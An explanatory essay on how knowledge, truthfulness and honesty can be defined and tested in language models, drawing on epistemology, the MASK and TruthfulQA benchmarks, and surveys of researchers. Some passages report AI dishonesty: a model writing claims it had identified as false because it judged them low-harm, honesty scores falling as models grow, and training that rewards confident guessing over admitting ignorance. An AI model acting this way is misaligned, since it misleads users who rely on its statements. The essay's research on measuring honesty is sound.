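# Formalising knowledge and truthfulness in language models

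## What do knowledge, truthfulness and honesty mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and answers questions by generating text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People say that a model "knows" that Paris is the capital of France, or that it "lied" about a source. When applied to people, these words have fairly clear meanings. Someone who knows something is right about it, and someone who lies says something they don't believe. For a language model, the words need definitions that someone could check, but no agreed definition covers both what a model knows and whether it tells the truth.

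### How a model produces a statement

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far, runs it through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. The model's parameters are the numbers that store what it has learned. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while it answers. The activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they change with every text.

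Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a probability distribution over text, an estimate of how likely each string of words is to appear in writing of that kind. The training text has no "true" and "false" labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the text contained no errors, a model that fits the distribution well would still generate errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays.

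Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney" (the figures are illustrative). The 0.8 is the probability that "Canberra" comes next in the text, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. If the text attributes the same words to a quiz contestant who is about to lose, the probability of "Sydney" rises, although the capital is still Canberra.

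In the second stage, post-training, the model answers questions, people or other programs grade the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grades act as something like a label for truth, but graders make mistakes or reward the wrong thing. OpenAI gives the example of a test that awards one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A model that guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. The finished model's answers don't come with these grades, and it states a guessed birthday as confidently as a well-documented one.

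A model may still have an inner state that tracks the truth. Predicting text about capitals is easier for a system that has stored which city is the capital of which country, so training may well produce such a store. Engineers don't build or label such a store themselves, so researchers have to find out whether it exists.

### The basic terms

A *proposition* is the claim a sentence expresses, which can be true or false. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" express the same proposition. A *belief* is an inner state by which a system treats a proposition as true. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, partly because, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, some theories define belief in terms of an internal representation and others in terms of a pattern of behaviour.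 Experimenters tend to use a working definition instead. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) look for consistency. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also direct a traveller to Paris if the traveller asks only for the way to the French capital.

*Knowledge* requires a belief that is true, and not just by luck. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Suppose a model learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia from a spoof list of capitals, whose author chose cities at random and happened to get that one right. The model's belief would be true, but few people would call it knowledge.

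A model is *truthful* when it says what is true, and *honest* when it says what it believes to be true, even if the belief is mistaken. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report an offside and he calls it, he is honest but not truthful.

A *calibrated* model assigns probabilities to its statements that match how often they turn out to be true, so about 80% of the statements it gives as 80% certain are right. Calibration is measured over a set of answers, and a model can be calibrated while knowing very little. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say that it doesn't know, while a model that knows some Māori has the harder task of estimating how likely its answer is to be right.

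Writers use these words inconsistently. In its published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic lists "truthful" as a part of honesty. It explains the word, in a passage quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true, which is honesty in the sense above. Conversely, Ren and colleagues complain that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty tests as checking for "accurate and factual information", which is truthfulness. Anyone who compares two results on "honesty" therefore has to look at what each team measured.

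### One question, four models

Suppose a user asks four models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. Many people think it is Sydney, and a model might make the same mistake.

| The model believes it is | The model says | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |

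A model could believe that Australia's capital is Sydney and still say "Canberra" if it had a reason to say something other than what it believes. It might have learned that graders like the answer "Canberra", or it might be trying to mislead the user and accidentally tell the truth. An ordinary lie would be to say "Sydney" while believing the capital is Canberra.

The table leaves out a kind of dishonesty that involves no false statement. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) use an old example from linguistics. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but does not mention that she went out with him the night before. A model could do the same to a user who asks whether Sydney is Australia's capital, by replying that the prime minister has an official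 residence there. This would mislead the user even though the statement is true and the model may well believe it.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty is about giving the other person good reason to trust you to cooperate, and that saying what you believe is only part of that. This is a better account of what people mean by the word, but it is much harder to test, since a tester would have to judge the purpose of each conversation and what the listener could fairly expect. Ren and colleagues, for instance, count only explicit falsehoods, not omissions.

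### The three links

An account of both knowledge and truthfulness has to connect a model's output, its internal state, and the world. The output must be a claim that is true or false, an internal state must track the truth other than by luck, and the output must report that state.

If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model writes "Sydney", it has said something false. But if the user wanted a line for a quiz contestant who gets the question wrong, the model has asserted nothing about Australia. Anthropic draws this distinction in its constitution, where the honesty principles cover only Claude's own assertions. Knowing whether a model made an assertion still doesn't tell us what it believes.

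Suppose researchers could look inside the model and establish that it believes Canberra is the capital, and that it does so because its training text contained good evidence. This would connect the model's internal state to the truth, but the model might still answer "Sydney" to a user who insists on hearing it. Suppose instead they established that the model always reports what it believes. A model that believed the capital was Sydney would meet this standard and still misinform everyone who asked.

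The most common test compares a model's answers with a reference list, where "Canberra" is the correct answer. Two of the four models say "Canberra", so this kind of test can't distinguish the one that is right and honest from the one that is wrong about Australia and dishonest about what it believes.

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each item concerns a proposition with a known answer. The testers first put the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask it about the same proposition three times without any pressure, with two more indirect questions if the answer is a yes or a no, and count a consistent answer as the model's belief. A second language model works out what each reply commits the first model to. The honesty score compares the reply under pressure with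 the belief, and the accuracy score compares the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

MASK's method is limited because it infers a model's "belief" from the model's own outputs, generated under less pressure. If a model misreports its inner state even without pressure, MASK will record the misreport as the belief.

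Results from 2026 show the same separation in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 (right answers minus wrong ones) on factual questions without web access. Among Claude models, only Mythos 5 scored higher, and by less than the margin of error. Yet on MASK, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The drop came from cases where the standing instructions called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model identified the claim as false in its written reasoning, judged the request "low-harm", and wrote the text anyway.

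That looks like the model that believes the answer is Canberra but says "Sydney". A defender could reply that a conspiracy text written on request is closer to the quiz contestant's line than to an assertion. Even this fairly clear case therefore depends on how one links outputs to propositions.

Other teams' results support the same conclusion, without suggesting that factual models have to be dishonest. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, GPT-5 had the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14), whereas its predecessor GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models, though, the two scores were slightly positively correlated. In the MASK results of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model and most of the models it was compared with scored around 45% for honesty, while OpenAI's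 gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

### Where the distinction came from

In AI research, the distinction between truthfulness and honesty took its present form in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for regulating what AI systems say. Evans and colleagues worried about systems that choose whatever statements best serve some purpose, such as closing a sale. They defined three properties as conditionals. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and "undeluded" if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. They assumed only a minimal account of truth, in which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

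Evans and colleagues wanted standards for truthfulness rather than honesty, for two reasons. First, people can check a statement against the world without deciding what it would mean for an AI system to believe something. Second, if a system must be honest but is rewarded for saying something false, training can push it into believing the falsehood, which they called "strategic delusion". For example, a company that profited from people thinking Sydney was the capital of Australia could train a model to think so too, and the model would pass every honesty check. Because nobody can avoid all error, they proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

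Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that the loophole comes from too narrow a definition of honesty. Someone who talks themselves into a belief so that they can assert it with a clear conscience is carrying out a dishonest plan, even if the assertion is sincere. This seems right as a point about the concept, but it does not help the checker much, because the checker would now have to uncover the plan as well as the belief.

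Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) had shown in *TruthfulQA*, a month before *Truthful AI*, why training itself produces falsehoods. They distinguished two kinds of error. Some errors occur because a model has learned its training text too poorly, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123. A better model should make fewer of these. Other errors occur because a model imitates false claims in the text. If many people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts their writing well will write it too. They called these errors "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely in the training text, and wrote 817 questions to provoke them.

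The best model tested in TruthfulQA was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant, and the largest models generally did worst. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The test's design partly explains this pattern, because the researchers had tried over half of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it reliably got right. But the pattern also appeared in other model families.

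Ren and colleagues report that still larger models have since reversed the trend. The explanation for it has lasted, and so has a gap that Lin and colleagues acknowledged: they could not systematically decide whether a model that gives a false answer "knows" the true one. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, so they had to grade informativeness separately because a model that never answered would have had a perfect score for truthfulness.

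### Why people need more than a reference list

Truthfulness is a useful standard because somebody can look up the answer, as with the capital of Australia in an atlas. But people also act on answers they can't check, and better models will give them more of these. Evans and colleagues compared the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The Claude constitution, in a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, cites the growing capability and influence of AI systems as a reason to hold them to a stricter standard of honesty than people.

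A person may be unable to check a system's answer even when both have the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates with a laser scanner and streams the readings to a human operator. The operator can't interpret the readings, while the drone's system may have a good estimate of the size and distance of the objects around it. If the operator asks whether the path is clear, they can't check the answer before acting on it. They need reasons to think that the system's estimate is accurate and that its answer matches that estimate.

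## Which definitions of knowledge can be tested on a model?

The drone's estimate might be accurate only by luck, like the belief of the model that learned Australia's capital from a spoof list. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such cases lack that knowledge requires, and testing each answer would require researchers to measure something different in a model.

The traditional view is that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons for believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also happens to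 have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

A model can end up in the same position. Suppose a user gives it a railway's official timetable and asks when the next train to Canberra leaves. The timetable lists a train at 9:14. It expired last week, although nothing on the page shows this, and the new timetable happens to list a train at 9:14 too. The model's answer, "9:14", is true, and the model can cite an official source for it. A benchmark would mark the answer correct, and so would a tester who also checked the model's reasons.

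### What the replies to Gettier would have a researcher measure

According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism (1979), a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. This suits machine learning, since a researcher can run a process thousands of times and count the errors, but it is hard to say which process to test. A model that has read both official and expired timetables has used one reliable process and one unreliable one. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that the problem is worse for language models, because pretraining, data filtering, prompts and tools each allow further descriptions of the process. A model could score 99% on capitals, 70% on geography and 40% on questions about small towns, and all three figures would describe the process that produced the answer "Canberra"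 to a question about Australia's capital.

Robert Nozick (1981) instead held that somebody who knows a proposition would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different and it remained true. The 9:14 answer fails the first condition, because the model would have given it even if the new timetable had no such train.

To test this on a model, a researcher would have to change the fact and see whether the answer changes. For a fact stored in the model's parameters, the result depends on when the change happens. If Australia had moved its capital to Sydney in 1950, atlases and newspapers would have reported the move, and a model trained on them would presumably answer "Sydney". If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, an already trained model would still answer "Canberra". A team could approximate the 1950 case by training a small model on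 altered text.

Linda Zagzebski and other virtue theorists hold that a person knows something when they get it right because of an intellectual virtue, such as care for the truth. In Zagzebski's example, a conscientious judge convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence, but someone secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer before sentencing. The judge sentences the right man, but not because of his virtue. To apply this definition to a model, a tester would need to find what caused its answer and decide whether that cause counts as a virtue. Ernest Sosa compares knowledge to a shot that hits the target through skill, and his version may be easier to apply because it depends less on motive. But *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model's outputs only resemble judgments, since the mechanism behind them is not a form of judgment.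 If that is right and virtue requires judgment, a model would have no virtue to test for.

Timothy Williamson thinks the search for extra conditions is a mistake, and that philosophers should take knowledge as basic and use it to explain belief and justification. This gives a tester no list of conditions to check, but knowledge could still have observable effects on behaviour. Williamson describes a burglar who ransacks a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. A burglar whose belief was true but fell short of knowledge might have based it on something false, discovered the error and gone home. A tester could look for similar persistence by giving a model misleading evidence and checking whether it keeps its answer, but a model that keeps its answers regardless of the evidence would also pass.

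### Five definitions written for language models

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists and philosophers, tried to make such accounts of knowledge usable. *Defining Knowledge* gives five definitions of what it would take for a model to know a proposition *p*.

| Definition | The model knows *p* if | What a tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true and the model believes it in a strengthened sense | Answers about *p*, everything it implies and anything that contradicts it |
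| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model believes it, and people can inspect a rationale for it | A sound derivation, or a training text that clearly states *p* |
| Basic knowledge | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | A way to find the bank and read it |
| Virtue | *p* is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief | The cause of the answer, in the network or its training text |
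| Prediction | The model probably knows *p* and its relevant consequences, in the true-belief sense | Answers to a sample of relevant questions |

They say a model "believes" *p* when it gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives, for example when it is more confident that Berlin is the capital of Germany than that Hamburg is. Raw probability would be a poor test, because a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. Whether high confidence is enough for belief is a separate dispute.

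The strengthened sense of belief comes from Crispin Sartwell, who argued in 1992 that knowledge is just true belief. Lucky guesses are no problem for him, because he doesn't count a guess as a belief. A belief has to fit into a system of other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into three conditions:

- The model believes *p*.
- If *p* implies *q*, the model believes *q*, whatever *q* is.
- The model believes no *q* that implies that *p* is false.

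Some of the other translations are looser. Fierro and colleagues attribute justified true belief to Nozick, who is better known for the truth-tracking account above. Their "knowledge bank" also differs from Williamson's account because it can contain falsehoods, while Williamson holds that nobody can know what isn't true. On the most extreme reading, the bank is the model's output, so a model counts as knowing whatever it outputs. Fierro and colleagues recommend against using this version. A separate store of facts attached to a model would be a more promising bank.

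Most experiments use a weaker criterion than any of the definitions that require truth. The common method since 2019 has been to give a model an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" and count the fact as known if the model continues with "Berlin". A model could pass this test and still answer "Hamburg" when the question is worded differently.

### The platypus test

Fierro and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to show how far the definitions can disagree. They tested the proposition *p* that platypuses are mammals. The model answered yes when asked directly, and also answered that platypuses have fur, which follows from their being mammals. But it then answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, those last two beliefs imply that *p* is false, so the model did not meet the true-belief definition.

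The model met the justified-true-belief definition. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed what makes an animal a mammal, noted that platypuses are warm-blooded, have fur and produce milk, and explained that they are monotremes, a small group of egg-laying mammals. It also met the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and so rarely leads to a wrong prediction.

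The failure may be due more to how English generalisations work than to Llama-3. People say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't, and "mammals do not lay eggs" can allow exceptions in the same way. The model's longer answer contrasted platypuses with "most other mammals", which fits that reading. If the tester had asked whether *any* mammal lays eggs, the model might not have contradicted itself. Fierro and colleagues point out that they tried only one consequence for each condition and that a real test would need a large sample.

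The pass on justification is no more secure, because the model wrote its explanation on request, and a correct explanation need not describe what produced the original "yes". A better test of whether the model responds to reasons would be to change the evidence and measure how its confidence changes. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports such an experiment. Models were confident and accurate when the prompt contained true, relevant evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, when it should have made no difference.

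### Why no model could pass the strictest definition

The requirement to believe everything that *p* implies looks like ordinary consistency. It is in fact far more demanding, as the logic of knowledge makes clear. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded this field with *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). His idea was to consider every way the world could be, as far as an agent can tell. The agent knows *p* if *p* is true in all of them. Writing K*p* for "the agent knows *p*", a standard version of the logic has these principles:

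- K*p* → *p*. If the agent knows *p*, then *p* is true.
- K(*p* → *q*) → (K*p* → K*q*). If the agent knows that *p* implies *q*, and knows *p*, it knows *q*.
- K*p* → KK*p*. If the agent knows *p*, it knows that it knows *p*.

Logicians add a rule that the agent knows whatever logic alone can prove, since a logical truth holds in every possible world. If *p* logically implies *q*, logic can prove *p* → *q*, so the agent knows that *p* implies *q*. If it also knows *p*, then by the second principle it knows *q*. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which is called logical omniscience. For example, an agent that knew the rules of chess would know the best move in every position.

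No finite system is like this. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of standard (first-order) logic, whether it is a logical truth. The infinite number of consequences would not be an obstacle by itself, because a system can compute answers it doesn't store, as a calculator does for any addition problem that fits on its display.

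Fierro and colleagues' strengthened notion of belief has the same defect. Every proposition implies all logical truths, so a model that believes in this sense that platypuses are mammals must also believe all of them. Taken literally, the true-belief definition implies that no model or person knows anything. A tester can show that a model fails the definition by finding one contradiction, but no number of correct answers can show that it passes.

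The prediction definition avoids this by counting only relevant consequences and requiring only that the model probably believe them. Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold of 95%. A tester can check this with a sample of consequences, although someone has to decide which ones are relevant. A model might count as knowing that platypuses are mammals for a school quiz but not for a zoology course.

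Justification logic, which Sergei Artemov developed, keeps track of reasons instead. It replaces K*p* with *t*:*p*, meaning that *t* is a reason for *p*. If *s* is a reason for *p* → *q* and *t* is a reason for *p*, then *s*·*t* is a reason for *q*. A consequence that takes a million steps to derive needs a correspondingly long reason, and a tester can check whether the model has it. Nozick went further and denied that knowledge carries over to consequences. He thought people can know they have hands without knowing they aren't brains in vats being fed false experiences, because a brain in a vat would also believe it wasn't one. On his account, a model that misses a consequence of *p* may still know *p*.

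### Which definitions researchers accept

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The virtue definition did best, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 4 or 5. Justified true belief came next, at 47% and 57%. Both groups rejected the knowledge bank definition, with 84% of philosophers disagreeing with it.

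Computer scientists and philosophers disagreed about defining knowledge as true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. About 60% of philosophers also rejected the prediction definition, which is the closest to how computer scientists test models in practice. Computer scientists were divided on it.

Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to test the most popular definition. The most practical one has little support among philosophers, perhaps partly because the questionnaire used the word "useful", which could suggest that trivial facts don't count as knowledge. The questionnaire also left out the true-belief definition's requirement that a model believe every consequence of what it knows. Computer scientists might have liked that definition less if they had seen this requirement.

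The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now, and whether they could have it in theory.

| | Have it now: yes | Have it now: no | Could have it: yes | Could have it: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 11% | 54% | 24% | 33% |
| Computer scientists | 34% | 31% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided, thought the question unclear or gave some other answer. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists. They answered in 2024 or earlier, so the figures for "now" concern much weaker models than today's.

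### Right answers with wrong explanations

The virtue and justification definitions both depend on why a model got something right. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested this on tasks where a computer could check the model's action and its explanation separately. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, tested between December 2025 and January 2026.

In one task the model tried to make short programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. It received a few hardware measurements, gave an explanation for why the program was slow, chose one of 12 changes and then received the result. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. On one program the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from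 slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%.

The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network. It could see directly whether training was going well, and 90% of its explanations held up, but only 60% of its changes helped. It once correctly worked out that a new training algorithm had made learning unstable, but its fix failed, and the network's error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

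Chacón Sartori calls the compiler successes "epistemic luck", but whether they were lucky depends on how the model chose the changes. He explains them by saying that the model had absorbed decades of sound advice about compilers from its training text. If so, a reliable process produced the changes, and Goldman could count them as competent even though the model gave the wrong reasons. If the model instead chose a change because of its false theory about cache misses, it was lucky in the way Smith was.

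The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because it compares the explanation with the hardware and not with whatever caused the model's choice. Philosophers call the connection between a belief and the reasons it is based on the basing relation. A person knows something only if they believe it because of their good reasons. To test for this connection in a model, a researcher would have to alter the model's reasoning and see whether its choice changed, or find the cause inside the network.

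The percentages are not robust. Chacón Sartori estimates the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 points, and the study used only two kinds of task. In a side experiment that varied how many past results the model saw, its changes helped at most 33.3% of the time on average, far below the 72% in the main result. The study does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the model acted for a good reason.

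Luck can also enter through the software around a model. An agent might save a guess with a tool and later read it back as though it were an observation. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) proposes that such systems keep observations, calculations and generated text strictly apart, so that a model's own claim can't become evidence for itself. It argues that this rules out the conditions for Gettier cases without settling what knowledge is. The separation would stop circular evidence, but Gettier's examples don't depend on circular evidence, and neither does the case of the expired timetable, which is a real document that the model read.

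### A profile instead of a verdict

Reynolds proposes describing the ways in which facts can influence an answer, instead of asking for a yes or no. He calls this description a truth-tracking profile. The profile belongs to an "arrangement", his term for the model together with the prompt, documents, tools and human reviewers actually in use for a task. The same model therefore has different profiles with and without a calculator.

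A laboratory might write "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" after measuring the sample with a calibrated instrument, and somebody could discover a mistake by checking the instrument against a standard. A model working from text alone might write the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence could be true in both cases, but if the amount of lead were different, only the laboratory's answer would change.

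Reynolds gives some weight to what a model learns from text. When a model outputs "Canberra", the answer draws on the work of generations of mapmakers who corrected one another's mistakes. He calls this derivative answerability, and it exists only if the corrections were aimed at the truth. A model trained on propaganda lacks it, because the editors corrected the text to fit the party line. Live answerability, by contrast, requires a route by which a new fact can still change the answer.

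To catch and repair new errors, an arrangement needs access to the facts and a way to detect mismatches that doesn't repeat the original mistake. The mismatch has to be specific enough to act on, and someone or something must then correct the answer in time. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the warnings, the arrangement can detect its errors but can't correct them.

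Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, who lays down conditions for knowledge. Reynolds means whatever makes correct answers likely to hold up when circumstances change. This looser definition gives him predictions that can fail. Suppose a medical system has to answer some questions from published guidelines and others from a patient's current condition. A search tool should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring instrument should help mainly with the questions about the patient. If search helped equally with both, the distinction between these routes would be in doubt. Reynolds has so far tried his method of analysis only on simulated data, and he accepts that the profile isn't worth having if a simpler count of the relevant information predicts results just as well.

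The drone's operator would probably find a profile more useful than a ruling on whether the drone "knows" that the path is clear, because a profile would show which mistakes the system could catch. It also offers a way around the generality problem, since the tester has to describe the process before seeing the results. By design, a profile gives no overall score, so someone who needs a threshold, such as a regulator deciding whether a system may give medical advice, would still have to choose one.

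### Can models tell "believes" from "knows"?

None of these definitions requires a model to understand the word "know". A model could know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still get confused when somebody says they believe it is Sydney. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this understanding in 15 models, all now old, with 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. It found that the models had a weak grasp of the rule that what somebody knows must be true.

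The team later extended the study to 24 models. Some prompts took the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is yes whether or not X is true. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. They did much better when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X". The newer models' accuracy on these prompts fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false, so they can evidently distinguish a belief from a fact.

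A newer experiment suggests that the models were mostly answering the wrong question. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave 10 open-weight models the same kind of prompt, but replaced "believe" with each of 18 expressions. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the answers involved checking whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, 25% of those answers were right, compared with 76% of the answers that did not involve this check.

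Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction not to check the facts. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and similar verbs, while an instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore do the task much better than the original results suggested, though they still got about one in five wrong even though the correct answer is always yes. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

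Checking facts is usually a good habit. A psychiatrist's note-taking assistant should record a patient's false belief as the patient's belief. But an assistant that has learned never to check facts would also fail to warn a user who is about to act on a mistake.

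## What makes a model's output true or false?

Checking a model's answer against the facts requires knowing what the answer claims. Most people would say that a model makes a true claim when it writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but some philosophers think a model's words have no meaning and so can't be true or false.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises. First, words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. Second, language models don't have those intentions.

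For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita, who sees something in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment, and on that reading the sentence is true, so her intention must make it false. They extend the point to all words, because any sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to settle which one the speaker is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Speakers needn't think about any of this, since it is enough that a thought about flying mammals led Sita to say "bat".

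The second premise rests on how models work. A model receives text as numbered tokens, many of which aren't whole words, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the club. Training adjusts the model only to predict tokens. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything inside it distinguishes language from these other data. Sita draws on memories of trains and stations when she gives someone directions on the New York subway, but they argue that a model has stored only which tokens tend to occur together.

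This premise is the weaker of the two. "Bat" has the same representation in every text only at the start of the calculation. Later layers combine it with the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this is only a statistical difference and not a thought about animals. But we need experiments to find out whether a model stores facts or only word patterns, and a description of the training method isn't enough.

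### Where else the meaning could come from

One reply is that models borrow meaning from the people who wrote their training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024). Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her maths teacher. Her statement is false, because Gödel proved incompleteness, but it is still about Peano, even though she knew nothing about him before. She picked up the name from people who use it to refer to him, and a model could do the same.

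Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name's reference also requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but think it could be so minimal that a model might have it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) don't appeal to intentions at all. They argue that a name can refer to the main causal source of the information that a system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer. This objection assumes that a model has one entry for each name, so it is weaker if the model distinguishes the two men by context.

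Other philosophers think that a word gets its meaning from its role among other words. On this view, someone means *and* by "and" if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) use this idea to argue that some model outputs are meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, switching on only when both of its inputs are on, without meaning anything, because the pattern amounts to *and* only if A and B are already claims. Whether or not this reply succeeds for logical words, "Canberra" seems to need some connection to a city.

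Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare a model to a photocopier. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant, even though the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a copier preserves its input, whereas a model writes new sentences. They add that the model would have the same parameters if its training text had come from a community whose language had the same word patterns as English but different meanings. But a photocopier is just as insensitive to meaning, and its copies still mean something, so the better objection is that a model changes the text too much to count as a copier.

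DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, looks at how an output functions, without asking whether the model has a mind. If a model's output to a customer is "Your package will arrive on Tuesday", it functions as a knowledge claim, and anyone can ask whether the model had evidence for it. A model without access to the tracking data had no such evidence, even if the package does arrive on Tuesday.

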